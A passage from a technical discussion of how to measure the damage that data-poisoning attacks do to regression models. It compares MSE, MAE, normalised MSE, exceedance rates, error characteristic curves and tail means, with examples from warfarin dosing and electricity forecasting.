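Halving the errors gives a much lower MSE and even a slightly lower MAE, but saves nobody. Counting the predictions past the limit gives the opposite answer, which is more sensible. Squaring is reasonable when harm grows faster than the error, but not beyond the point where the harm cannot get any worse. Harm may grow this way in demand forecasting, where small errors waste a little fuel and larger ones bring expensive emergency generators into use.

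### What the gap between RMSE and MAE reveals

The RMSE can never be smaller than the MAE, and it can never be more than √n times as large:

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The left-hand side follows from an identity that *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a study of measures for ocean forecasts, uses to explain why the two differ:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

A variance cannot be negative, so the RMSE is at least as large as the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size, as in attack A. The right-hand side follows from expanding (Σ|e|)², which gives every e² plus the products of different errors' sizes. None of these products is negative, so Σe² is at most (Σ|e|)². Dividing both by n and taking square roots shows that the RMSE is at most √n times the MAE. It reaches this limit when all of the error is in a single case.

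The gap therefore measures how unevenly the errors are spread. In attack B the variance of the absolute errors is 25 − 2.84² = 16.9, and in attack C it is 74.3. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is easier to compare across tasks. It is 1 when all errors are equal and about 1.25 when they are normally distributed around zero. The ratio is 1.76 for attack B and 2.50 for attack C, and the maximum for 100 cases is 10. A higher ratio after poisoning suggests the attack has concentrated its damage in a minority of cases.

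A falling ratio suggests the reverse. Müller and colleagues' abstract reports a 1.5-fold rise in MSE, which would make the RMSE about 1.22 times its clean value. The median MAE in their warfarin experiment rose further, to 1.29 times its clean value. If both figures describe the same models, the poison made many doses moderately worse rather than a few much worse. The number of acceptable doses fell by about a fifth, which fits that reading, though the abstract does not state which model its MSE figure comes from.

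RMSE and MAE can move in opposite directions. From attack A to attack C, MAE falls from 5 to 3.76 while RMSE rises from 5 to 9.41. A team that reported only one measure could describe the same change as either an improvement or a near doubling of the error.

MAE and RMSE together do not determine how many predictions are dangerous. Attack B has an MAE of 2.84 and an RMSE of 5, and with a safe limit of 10 units, four of its errors are unsafe. A test set with one error of 43.8 and 99 errors of about 2.43 has the same MAE and RMSE but only one unsafe error. A test set with 20 errors of 11.1 and 80 of about 0.78 also has the same values, but 20 of its errors are unsafe.

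### Outliers in training data, in predictions and in test answers

A common recommendation for handling outliers is to use robust methods, whose results extreme values cannot easily change. In a poisoning experiment, whether this is good advice depends on where the extreme values are.

Large errors may be in the training data. Least squares minimises a mean of squares, so one false record with an extreme enough response value can tilt the fitted line as far as the attacker likes. Experiments usually rule this out by keeping the poison within the range of genuine data, as Jagielski and colleagues do. The learner can also choose a less sensitive loss. Huber regression squares small residuals but counts large ones in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of an extreme response value. It is not a dependable defence, since in one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests its MSE was 3.28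 times that of an undefended ridge model. The choice of loss for fitting a model is separate from the choice of measure for evaluating it. A model fitted with a robust loss can still be judged by MSE, and the evaluator should judge all competing models by the same measure.

Training records that lie far from the line also do not, by themselves, show that predictions have become worse. Wen and colleagues use an attacker's objective that compares the total loss on the poisoned training set, including the false records, with the loss on the clean set, and adjusts for the difference in size. A false record far from the line increases this quantity even if no real case resembles it. The objective measures how widely the attacker has scattered the training data, so the test MSE is still needed to measure the effect on predictions.

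The extreme values may instead be errors on test cases whose recorded answers are correct, which are the damage the experiment is supposed to measure. In that case, replacing the mean with a median or discarding the largest errors before averaging removes evidence of the damage, and in attacks B and C it removes all of that evidence.

Finally, a test answer may itself be wrong. Even in a trusted test set, a clerk can mistype a number. Suppose that one of the 100 correct answers is 40 and someone has entered it as 400. The clean model predicts 42 and the model poisoned by attack A predicts 45, so both appear to be wrong by more than 350 units:

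| With one answer mistyped | MSE | MAE | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1,285.6 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Attack A | 1,285.0 | 8.50 | 5 |

The MSE makes the poisoned model look very slightly better because its prediction is closer to the mistyped value. The MAE ranks the models correctly but exaggerates both errors, and the typing error doesn't affect the median. This is the only one of the three situations where a robust measure clearly helps.

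Widespread small errors in the test answers lower the ratio of the poisoned model's MSE to the clean model's. Random noise with a standard deviation of s, unrelated to the models' errors, adds s² on average to the MSE of both models. If s is 5, the clean model's MSE in the hundred-case example rises from 4 to 29 and attack A's from 25 to 50. The difference is still 21, but the ratio falls from 6.25 to 1.7. One experiment in the *Internet of Predictable Things* study added noise to the demand data in both the training and test sets. If the study scored its forecasts against the noisy demand figures, part of the measured error came from the noise in those figures and would have appeared even with a perfect forecaster.

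A typing error and a dangerous prediction affect the median in the same way, because both are large numbers at the end of the list. An evaluator can tell them apart, so it is sensible to look up the cases with the largest errors, correct any recorded answers that are wrong, and leave the genuine errors in. This takes perhaps an afternoon for a test set of a few hundred cases.

### The debate over RMSE and MAE

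Forecasters have debated these two measures for years, though not in the context of poisoning. In *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, Willmott and Matsuura (2005) objected that researchers widely misread RMSE as the average error. They pointed out that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary and the square root of the number of errors, so a change in RMSE doesn't show which of the three changed. They recommended the MAE, which depends only on the average size.

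In *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) estimated monthly rainfall at weather stations across South America from the readings of surrounding stations and compared the estimates with the recorded values. The RMSE was larger than the MAE by erratic amounts, and the gap was wider at some of the wetter stations near the equator, where rainfall varies more. They argued that policymakers who read the RMSE as a typical error will trust climate models less than they should, and that an RMSE reported without the MAE and sample size is nearly impossible to interpret.

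A larger test set does not by itself raise the RMSE, since copying every case leaves both the RMSE and the MAE unchanged. But the upper limit on the RMSE, √n × MAE, grows with the number of cases n, and so does the chance that the test set includes a rare and very large error. That higher chance is a reason to want a larger test set when measuring damage.

Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, defended the RMSE against calls to abandon it. Hodson (2022) later reviewed the dispute in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*. By his account, they held that RMSE is the best measure when errors are normally distributed, but they did not claim that it is always superior, and they advised using several measures together. They also favoured removing outliers, which in a poisoning study could remove the large errors that the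 study is meant to measure.

Hodson, a hydrologist at the US Geological Survey, thinks the dispute rests on a false choice. His argument starts from likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observations. Other things being equal, a higher likelihood makes a model more believable. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus Σe²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, so the model with the smallest MSE is the most likely one. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, the logarithm is a constant minus Σ|e|/b, where b sets the width of the distribution, and the model with the smallest MAE is the most likely one. Hodson therefore considers MSE right for normal errors and MAE right for Laplace errors, and he recommends other methods, including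 robust ones, for errors that follow neither distribution.

By his account, the debate goes back about two centuries, and researchers forgot it for a time before taking it up again. In 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that squared errors are the best choice for normally distributed data. He let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote, in which Eddington wrote that absolute errors often work better in practice because real data usually include a few observations that do not fit the normal curve.

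Hodson's argument is the most rigorous of the four, but its aim is to find the model that best explains the data. Someone measuring an attack already has two models and wants to know how much worse one of them is for the people who depend on it. Hodson's two cases also assume that errors arise independently from a known distribution. In a poisoning attack, an adversary has shaped the errors, so they need not be normal or Laplacian, and in attack C they are neither.

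Willmott and his colleagues are right that RMSE overstates the typical error, and the MAE is the better measure of how wrong an ordinary forecast is. In a safety study, though, the typical error often matters less than a few large ones. They object to RMSE's sensitivity to those large errors, but that sensitivity distinguishes attack C from attack A, which the MAE ranks in the wrong order. RMSE is still only a rough warning of harm, because the weight it gives to large errors comes from squaring them and has no connection to any injury or cost.

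Hodson warns that presenting both measures can be confusing when the evidence clearly favours one distribution. That advice seems wrong for poisoning, because the gap between the two measures gives information that neither gives alone. He accepts that a model's users often need further measures suited to particular tasks, and Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura urge researchers to show the whole distribution of errors as well as its average. Attacks A and B have equal MSEs, but a plot of their errors would show how they differ.

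### The trap in normalised MSE

A normalised measure has no units, and its meaning depends on the divisor. Suppose the correct answers in a test set have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A model that predicts 100 for every case, without distinguishing between cases, has an MSE equal to the variance, 100, and therefore an R² of 0. The formula that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use divides the MSE by the mean of the squared answers, which is 100² + 10² = 10,100. This gives the same model a normalised MSE of 100/10,100, or about 0.0099, which a reader could mistake for an error of 1% and so for an excellent result.

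If the answers in the hundred-case example have the same mean and standard deviation, the scores are as follows:

| Predictions | MSE | R² | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 4 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Attack A or B | 25 | 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| Attack C | 88.48 | 0.12 | 0.0088 |
| Always 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.0099 |

Attack C raises the model's squared error almost to that of always predicting the mean. R² shows this because it is close to zero, but the damage looks small in normalised MSE, which is below 1% throughout the table.

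The two measures are linked by a short formula. With m for the mean of the answers and s for their standard deviation,

normalised MSE = (1 − R²) × s²/(s² + m²)

When the mean is far from zero compared with the spread, the last factor is tiny and shrinks every score. A model that always predicts zero has a normalised MSE of 1, which is a sensible baseline only if zero is a sensible guess. The score also depends on where the measurement scale puts zero. If temperatures in a place average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a forecaster who always predicts the average gets a normalised MSE of 0.1 in degrees Celsius, about 0.02 in Fahrenheit and 0.0003 in kelvins, while R² is 0 on all three scales.

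Carnerero-Cano and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their experiments. Their scaling subtracts the clean training mean from every answer, so the test answers have a mean close to zero. If they calculated the score on these scaled answers, it is close to 1 − R², and a value near 1 means the model is about as good as guessing the average. The problem remains for readers who apply the formula to answers in their original units. It does not affect comparisons between two models on the same test set, because both scores have the same divisor, which cancels in their ratio.

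The choice of error measure affects comparisons between papers. Jagielski et al. and Carnerero-Cano et al. both test attacks on interest rates from the same lending platform, but the earlier study reports MSE with the rates scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the later one reports normalised MSE. An MSE of 0.0376 in the earlier study cannot be compared with a figure from the later one unless we know how much the scaled rates vary. If their standard deviation were 0.2, the MSE would correspond to a 1 − R² of 0.94, and the poisoned model would be barely better than guessing the average rate. If it were 0.3, 1 − R² would be 0.42, and the model would still be of some use.

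## Counting predictions outside a safe limit

People who depend on a prediction often know how large an error they can tolerate. A power company with 3 megawatts in reserve can cope with a forecast that is 2 megawatts too low, but not with one that is 4 too low. The exceedance rate measures damage as the share of test predictions whose error is larger than a stated limit, rather than as an amount of error.

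### Absolute, relative and one-sided limits

An absolute limit L is in the units of the answers:

exceedance rate = (number of test cases with |e| > L) / n

A relative limit r compares each error e with the correct answer y, so a case counts when |e|/|y| > r. A one-sided limit applies only to overestimates or only to underestimates. Since e is the prediction minus the correct answer, an overestimate counts when e > U and an underestimate counts when −e > V, where U and V can differ.

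In the hundred-case example, the safe limit is an absolute one of 10 units:

| | Clean model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 4 | 25 | 25 | 88.48 |
| Exceedance rate | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |

Attacks A and B did equal damage as measured by MSE, and attack C did 3.5 times as much. The exceedance rate was zero for attack A, while B and C each pushed four predictions outside the safe limit.

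The MSE puts an upper bound on the exceedance rate. Every error beyond the safe limit L adds more than L² to the sum of squared errors, so the rate can't be higher than MSE/L². With an MSE of 25 and a limit of 10, at most 25% of the predictions can be unsafe. The bound guarantees a low rate only when the MSE is far below L². Here it allows anything from 0 unsafe cases, as in attack A, to nearly 25.

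Each case counts at most once, so a single error, however large, raises the rate by at most 1/n. This also limits the effect of typing errors in the test answers. The mistyped answer of 400 that raised the clean model's MSE from 4 to 1,285.6 would raise its exceedance rate from 0 to 1%.

One-sided limits matter when only errors in one direction are dangerous. On the power company's three recorded days, the poisoned model's errors were −4 megawatts on the coldest day and +8 and +14 on the other two. With 3 megawatts in reserve, the company would have run short only on the coldest day, so the one-sided rate is one day in three. A two-sided limit of 3 megawatts would count all three days. The −4 error is the only one that would have cut off power to part of the town, but it contributes just 16 of the total squared error of 276, or about 6%.

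A two-sided rate can also stay the same while the danger changes. Ujjin, Pongbangli and colleagues (2025), in *A simple formula for predicting the warfarin dose in atrial fibrillation*, compared a dosing formula with a fixed dose of 3 mg a day for 520 Thai patients. The formula put 39.2% of them within 20% of the dose they needed, and the fixed dose put 38.7% in that range. But the fixed dose was more than 20% too high for 44.0% of the patients, against 27.3% for the formula. Neither method had been poisoned, but an attack that turned underdoses into overdoses would likewise expose more patients to bleeding without changing the two-sided rate.

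### Acceptable doses of warfarin

Müller and colleagues applied a relative limit in their warfarin experiment. They called a predicted dose acceptable if it was within 20% of the patient's true therapeutic dose, so the share of unacceptable doses is an exceedance rate with r = 0.2. They added 2% poison and left the models undefended. The table lists the models by the share of acceptable doses they lost:

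| Model | Fall in acceptable doses | Rise in MAE | Clean MAE | Poisoned MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 22.34% | 29% | 8.49 | 10.99 |
| LASSO | 22.31% | 32% | 8.49 | 11.20 |
| Elastic net | 21.25% | 30% | 8.52 | 11.07 |
| Kernel ridge | 21.07% | 31% | 8.41 | 10.98 |
| Support vector regression | 14.13% | 15% | 10.85 | 12.52 |
| Neural network | 11.41% | 23% | 10.05 | 12.33 |
| Huber regression | −1.09% | 1% | 8.40 | 8.46 |
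| Median of each column | 21.07% | 29% | 8.49 | 11.07 |

The headline result is in the bottom row, where the median MAE rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week and the number of patients with an acceptable dose fell by about 21%. No single model has all of these values, because each column's median comes from a different model or pair of models.

The 21% is a share of the doses that were acceptable before the attack, not of all patients, and the paper does not give their number. *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018), from which Müller's team took the 20% limit, provides a likely figure. On data from the same consortium, its ridge regression had an MAE of 8.52 and put 46.3% of patients within 20% of the right dose. If Müller's clean ridge model did equally well, the poison cut that share from about 46% to about 36% and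 raised the exceedance rate from 54% to 64%. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, about 100 fewer would get an acceptable dose. Reading the 21% as percentage points would roughly double that estimate.

The models can rank differently by MAE and by acceptable doses. The neural network's MAE rose by 23% and the support vector regressor's by 15%, yet the neural network lost fewer of its acceptable doses (11.4% against 14.1%). Suppose two patients each need 30 mg a week, and a dose is acceptable if its error is within 6 mg. If poisoning raises one patient's error from 5 to 7 mg, the total error grows by only 2 mg, but an acceptable dose becomes unacceptable. If it raises the other's from 12 to 25 mg, the total error grows by 13 mg, but the number of acceptable doses stays the same because that dose was already unacceptable. This would explain the neural network's results if its extra error fell mainly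 on patients whose doses were already unacceptable, but the published averages are not enough to confirm that it did.

A percentage fall also depends on the starting point, as the ratio of two MSEs does. The neural network and the support vector regressor had the highest errors before the attack, so they probably had fewer acceptable doses to lose. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the two algorithms with similar MAEs, 10.18 and 10.86, put 39% and 36% of patients within the limit. If they started from those shares, the neural network would end at about 35% and the support vector regressor at about 31%. Poisoned ridge regression would be slightly ahead of both at 36%, despite losing the largest percentage of its acceptable doses. A hospital choosing a model therefore needs to know the share of doses that are acceptable after poisoning as well as the percentage change.

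The net change also combines losses and gains. If 46 patients in 100 have acceptable doses before an attack and 36 have them afterwards, the attack may have made ten acceptable doses unacceptable, or it may have made 20 unacceptable and accidentally corrected ten others. Huber regression's small gain in acceptable doses could likewise include patients who lost one. Because the clean and poisoned models predict doses for the same patients, an evaluator can count the losses and gains separately. The losses matter more to a regulator, since correcting one patient's dose doesn't help another patient whom the attack harmed.

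### Changes in dose are not errors in dose

The warfarin results of Jagielski and colleagues are quantiles of the change from the clean model's dose, not of the error against the dose a patient needed. At a poisoning rate of 20%, for instance, the lower quartile for LASSO is 93.49%, which means that a quarter of patients had smaller changes and three-quarters had changes at least that large. The other quantiles translate in the same way:

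| Share of patients | LASSO: dose changed by at least | Ridge: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's loose wording makes the attack look milder than it was. Its introduction describes the 93.49% as the average change for 75% of patients, and its summary of results describes the 139.31% as the average change for half of them. Both figures are the smallest change in the group, so the averages must be higher. Even if every patient between two listed quantiles had the lower of the two changes, the averages would be about 170% and 208%. The paper also calls 359% a maximum, but a tenth of patients had changes at least that large under LASSO, and a tenth had changes of at least 460% under ridge regression.

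Readers could also misread the results because the paper lists quantiles of the clean doses beside the changes. The median dose of 30 mg and the median LASSO change of 139% are in the same row but may come from different patients, so multiplying them would not give a typical overdose.

Even so, the changes limit how many doses could have stayed acceptable, meaning between 80% and 120% of the true dose. An increase of more than 50% moves any acceptable dose above this range, because even a dose at 80% would rise past 120%. A cut of more than a third moves any acceptable dose below it, because even a dose at 120% would fall past 80%. At least three-quarters of the LASSO patients had changes of 93% or more, so at most a quarter could have kept an acceptable dose.

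Poisoning may have moved some other patients from an unacceptable dose to an acceptable one. A predicted dose that rose by 93% could be acceptable only if the clean model had predicted between 41% and 62% of what the patient needed. The paper does not report how many patients had clean predictions in that range. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose changed by at least 75% for half of the patients, so at most half could have kept an acceptable dose.

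The two warfarin studies are compatible, although one reports a loss of about a fifth of acceptable doses and the other reports doses more than doubling. Müller and colleagues used a tenth as much poison as the other study, and their attacker knew neither the model nor the training data. A fair comparison would run both attacks at the same poisoning rate and count acceptable doses in the same way.

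### Weaknesses of a single limit

With a limit of 20%, an error of 21% counts as unsafe but an error of 19% does not. For a patient who needs 30 mg a week, these errors are 6.3 and 5.7 mg, and a difference of 0.6 mg is unlikely to separate a safe dose from a dangerous one. This cutoff can exaggerate or hide the damage from an attack. Suppose that poisoning adds two percentage points to every patient's error. The exceedance rate rises by 30 percentage points if 30 of 100 patients had errors of 19% before the attack, but it doesn't rise at all if every error was below 15%.

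Beyond the limit, the size of an error doesn't affect the rate. Attack C's errors are twice as large as attack B's, but both attacks have a rate of 4%. Ignoring the difference is sensible if an error of 23 units is already fatal, but it is a serious omission if 23 units means a night in hospital and 46 means death. The next section covers the tail mean, the average of the worst few per cent of errors, which does reflect this difference.

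A relative limit also allows larger errors on larger answers. In the range of doses that Jagielski and colleagues list, 20% is 3.1 mg a week for a patient on 15.5 mg and 10.5 mg for a patient on 52.5 mg. This explains why one model in the study by Ma and colleagues was much more accurate for low-dose patients by MAE, but less accurate for them by the 20% limit. Its MAE was 8.11 mg for patients on low doses and 14.43 mg for those on high doses, but only 25% of the low-dose patients had a prediction within 20% of the right dose, against 42% of the high-dose patients.

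An absolute limit has the opposite problem. A limit of 7 mg a week (1 mg a day) would accept a 45% error on the 15.5 mg dose but reject a 14% error on the 52.5 mg dose. Ma and colleagues point out that even subtle changes can cause clots or bleeding in patients who need little warfarin, so a relative limit works better for this drug. A relative limit is a poor choice for electricity demand, because a 4-megawatt shortfall exceeds a 3-megawatt reserve whether the town is using 30 megawatts or 300.

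With either kind of limit, an overall rate can hide a group for which almost every prediction is outside the limit. *A prediction study of warfarin individual stable dose*, which predicted doses for Chinese patients after heart valve surgery, reports a model with 63.7% of its predictions in the ideal range. The share was 86.4% among patients on intermediate doses and 0.3% among those on low doses. The low-dose group was the smallest, so its errors barely affected the overall rate. Poisoning that ruined the predictions for such a group would also barely change the overall rate, which is a reason to publish the exceedance rate for each dose range.

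Finally, the choice of limit can decide which attack looks worst. The hundred-case example gives a different picture at each of these limits:

| Limit | Clean model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a limit of 4 units, attack A does by far the most damage, and at a limit of 30, only attack C does any. Someone who chose the limit after seeing the errors could support almost any conclusion.

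### Error characteristic curves

One remedy is to plot the result for every limit. Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, put the tolerated error on the horizontal axis and the share of predictions within it on the vertical axis. The curve's height at each limit is 1 minus the exceedance rate for that limit. A good model's curve climbs steeply towards 100%. They took the idea from ROC curves, which show how a classifier's rate of correct detections rises with its rate of false alarms.

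Their motivating example, which could almost describe attacks A and B, is a modeller who might have to choose between a model that fits nearly all the data loosely and one that fits tightly but fails catastrophically on a few points. Attack A's curve stays at 0 up to a tolerance of 5 and then jumps to 100%. Attack B's jumps to 96% at a tolerance of 2 and stays there until 23, where it reaches 100%. The curves cross at 5, so attack B leaves the better model when the tolerance is below 5, and attack A does when it is between 5 and 23.

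The curves also explain why the averages in the previous section disagreed. A case with an error of 23 exceeds every limit from 0 up to 23. It therefore adds 23/n to the area between the curve and the 100% line, and adding up all the cases gives the MAE. Writing R(t) for the exceedance rate at limit t,

MAE = ∫ R(t) dt

MSE = ∫ 2t R(t) dt

with both integrals running over all limits from 0 upwards. For attack B, R(t) is 100% for limits below 2 and 4% from there to 23, so the MAE is 2 + 0.04 × 21 = 2.84, as before. The MAE gives every limit equal weight, whereas the MSE weights each limit in proportion to its size. An exceedance rate uses one limit and discards the rest.

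Bi and Bennett say that one model dominates another when its curve is never below the other's. The dominant model is at least as good at every limit, so neither its MAE nor its MSE can be higher. The clean model dominates all three poisoned ones, and attack B's model dominates attack C's. The curves for A and C cross, so C's model can have the lower MAE while A's has the lower MSE. An evaluator needs to justify a choice of limit only when the curves cross, and should then report the limit at which they do.

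Bi and Bennett suggest summarising each curve by the area above it. Apart from a small difference in how they draw the curve, this area is the MAE, so it has the same faults. On one industrial dataset, their best model had an area of 0.2209 and an MAE of 0.2215. For a study of poisoning, the shape of the curve near the top is much more useful than the area.

Their drawing rule can cut off that part, because it ends the horizontal axis at the largest error made by a null model that always predicts the average answer. They chose this limit because a wider axis would squeeze the good models' curves into a corner. If the limit were 30 units in the hundred-case example, attack C's curve would run flat at 96% to the edge of the plot. A reader could tell that 4% of the errors exceeded 30 units, but not whether they were 31 or 3,000. The evaluator should extend the axis to the largest poisoned error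 or print that error beside the curve. Plotting the exceedance rate on a logarithmic scale also helps, because the steps from 10% to 1% and from 1% to 0.1% then take equal space.

Bi and Bennett also propose judging whether two curves differ with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical gap between them. The test is badly suited to rare, severe damage. The clean curve and attack B's are never more than 4 percentage points apart, but with 100 cases for each model, a gap must be about 19 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so four dangerous errors would be attributed to chance. The test also assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, but the clean and poisoned models share test cases.

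These curves treat overestimates and underestimates alike. Drawing a separate curve for each direction solves this. *ROC curves for regression* describes an alternative, which shifts all the predictions up or down by different constants and plots overestimation against underestimation for each shift.

### Where a limit should come from

The most defensible limits are based on the point at which harm begins. Gan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact*, tested software that predicts a patient's INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The target for most patients is between 2.0 and 3.0. The risk of bleeding rises significantly above 5.0, and the risk of clots rises below 1.5. They therefore chose error limits of 2.0 units, the distance from the top of the target range to 5.0, and 0.5 units, the distance from the bottom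 of the range to 1.5.

The common 20% limit has a weaker basis. Gan and colleagues note that an earlier study applied it to INR predictions without justifying the choice. For doses, Ma and colleagues reason that clinicians are likely to consider a larger difference clinically relevant. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data (2009)*, which introduced the consortium's dosing method, used the same limit to judge clinical value in 1,009 patients. But clinicians' agreement that a difference matters does not show how many more patients bleed when dose errors exceed 20%. Evidence of this is scarce. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a review of 14 studies from 2022 to 2025, found that only three reported any safety outcome, and that none had enough patients to detect a difference in major bleeding.

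More than half of the clean models' doses probably fell outside the 20% limit, which also suggests that the limit measures accuracy rather than safety. Doctors test patients' INR repeatedly and adjust the dose, so a poor first prediction doesn't necessarily injure anyone. It does lengthen the adjustment period, and Ujjin and colleagues note that fluctuations in INR, which are common early in treatment, raise the risk of both bleeding and clots. The 100 or so patients per 1,000 who would lose an acceptable dose in Müller's experiment would therefore be at greater risk, but it would be wrong to count them all as injured.

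In engineering the limit is sometimes known, such as the power company's reserve. When nobody knows how large an error must be to cause harm, an evaluator can derive a limit from the clean model, such as the error that only 5% of its predictions exceed. A rise from 5% to 15% would then show that large errors had become three times as common, but not that any of them were dangerous. A very accurate clean model would produce a limit far below any harmful error, and a poor one could produce a limit well above it. The evaluator should fix any limit before running the attack and publish the whole curve beside the rate at that limit, so that readers with a different tolerance can look up the rate at their own.

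## Measuring the worst errors, their direction and their cost

Attacks B and C have the same exceedance rate in the hundred-case example, so an evaluator needs a measure of how large the worst errors are to tell them apart.

### Quantiles, the maximum and the tail mean

To find an error quantile, the evaluator fixes a share of the cases and computes the corresponding error threshold, the reverse of the calculation for an exceedance rate. The 95th percentile, for example, is the smallest value that at least 95% of the absolute errors do not exceed. Financial risk managers call this quantity value-at-risk, or VaR.

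In attack B, 96 of the 100 errors are 2 units, so the 95th percentile is 2, the same as for the clean model. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn investors that the largest loss can grow a great deal without changing VaR, which is a percentile of losses. An attacker who knew that the evaluator reported only the 95th percentile could ruin five predictions in every hundred without affecting the score. The 99th percentile rises to 23 in attack B, but it would not change if an attack ruined only one prediction in a hundred.

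The maximum error reflects any ruined prediction in the test set, but it depends on a single case. The mistyped answer of 400 discussed earlier would give even the clean model a maximum error of 358. The maximum also tends to rise as the test set grows, so it is unsuitable for comparing results from test sets of different sizes.

The tail mean, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall, is the average of the worst few per cent of errors. With 100 cases, the worst 5% are the five largest errors. In attack B these are four errors of 23 and one of 2, so the tail mean is (4 × 23 + 2)/5 = 18.8.

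| | Clean model | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 2 | 5 | 23 | 46 |
| Maximum | 2 | 5 | 23 | 46 |
| Mean of worst 5% | 2 | 5 | 18.8 | 37.2 |
| Mean of worst 10% | 2 | 5 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| Mean of all errors (MAE) | 2 | 5 | 2.84 | 3.76 |

The tail mean equals the MAE when it covers all the cases, and the maximum absolute error when it covers only the worst one. Averaging over a smaller share of the cases puts more weight on the extreme errors but relies on fewer cases.

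Like the MSE, the tail mean keeps rising as errors grow, even after the harm has reached its limit, so it also ranks the wrong defence against attack C as better. The tail mean is 18.8 after halving the four large errors and 19.6 after fully restoring two patients.

### The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev

Sorting the errors and averaging the largest is enough when the tail contains a whole number of cases. A more general formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. Applied to absolute errors, with q for the share of cases in the tail and n for the number of test cases, it is

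tail mean = the smallest value, over all cut-offs c, of c + (1/(qn)) × Σ max(|e| − c, 0)

For each cut-off c, the evaluator adds up the amounts by which errors exceed c, divides the total by the number of cases in the tail, qn, and adds c. In attack B, qn is 5. A cut-off of 10 gives 10 + (4 × 13)/5 = 20.4, and a cut-off of 2 gives 2 + (4 × 21)/5 = 18.8, the smallest possible value. Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts one-fifth for every error above c, so it lowers the result only while more than five errors are above c. The cut-off that gives the smallest result is therefore the 95th percentile, and that result is the tail mean.

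Sarykalin and colleagues note that the tail mean is not in general the average of the losses beyond the quantile, although many people believe it is. In attack B, the worst 5% of the 100 errors are the four errors of 23 and one of the 96 errors of 2, so the tail mean is 18.8. Averaging only the errors above the 95th percentile gives 23, and averaging those at or above it gives 2.84, because that includes all 100 errors. When qn is not a whole number, the tail includes a fraction of a case. The worst 4.5% of 100 cases, for instance, are the four largest errors and half of the fifth. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to finite samples such as test sets.

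Differences in notation cause further mistakes. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for the confidence level, such as 95%. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the tail share, such as 5%. A reader who confused the two would average the worst 95% of the errors instead of the worst 5%.

An evaluator doesn't need the formula to measure damage, but a learner needs it to train a model with a low tail mean, because standard optimisation methods handle the formula well. An attacker could use the same formula to look for poison that raises the tail mean.

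### Small test sets and unstable tails

With 100 test cases, the mean error over the worst 5% (the tail mean) is an average of only five numbers. Suppose an attack raises the error from 2 to 23 on 4% of all the cases a model will be used on, and the evaluator draws 100 test cases at random. The true tail mean is 18.8. About 23% of such test sets contain two or fewer ruined cases, which gives a measured tail mean of at most 10.4. About 37% contain five or more, which gives a measured tail mean of 23.

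| Test cases | Cases in the worst 5% | Standard deviation of the measured tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.8 |

Small test sets also understate this damage on average. With 100 cases, the mean result is about 17.1, because ruined cases beyond the fifth don't raise the score, while each one short of five lowers it.

Sarykalin and colleagues write that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than estimates of CVaR. That is reasonable when losses vary smoothly, but poisoned errors may fall into two separate groups. In this example, the measured 95th percentile would be 2 in about 79% of test sets and 23 in the other 21%. Rarer damage can be missing from every measure. If an attack ruins 1% of cases, 37% of test sets of 100 cases would include no ruined predictions, and the evaluator would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing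 at least one.

Mulumudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a measured tail mean is likely to exceed the true one when very large losses are fairly common. The limit is inversely proportional to the tail share, so it is five times as large for the worst 1% as for the worst 5%. Halving it takes about four times as many test cases if the losses have a finite variance, and more when extreme losses are more common, with eight times as many needed in one of the heavier-tailed situations they cover. They also show that a single observation can occasionally reverse a choice between models based on the tail mean, even when one model is clearly better, so someone choosing between two defences should repeat the comparison on several splits of the data.

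Mulumudi and colleagues also propose a steadier estimate that caps extreme losses. It suits training on data that may contain false records, but on a trusted test set it has the same drawback as discarding the largest errors.

### Shift and scatter

All the measures so far in this section ignore whether a prediction is too high or too low. The simplest measure of direction is the mean signed error, or bias, written m here. Each error e equals m plus its own departure from m. When the evaluator squares this sum and averages over the cases, the cross term vanishes because the departures average zero, leaving

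MSE = m² + variance of the signed errors

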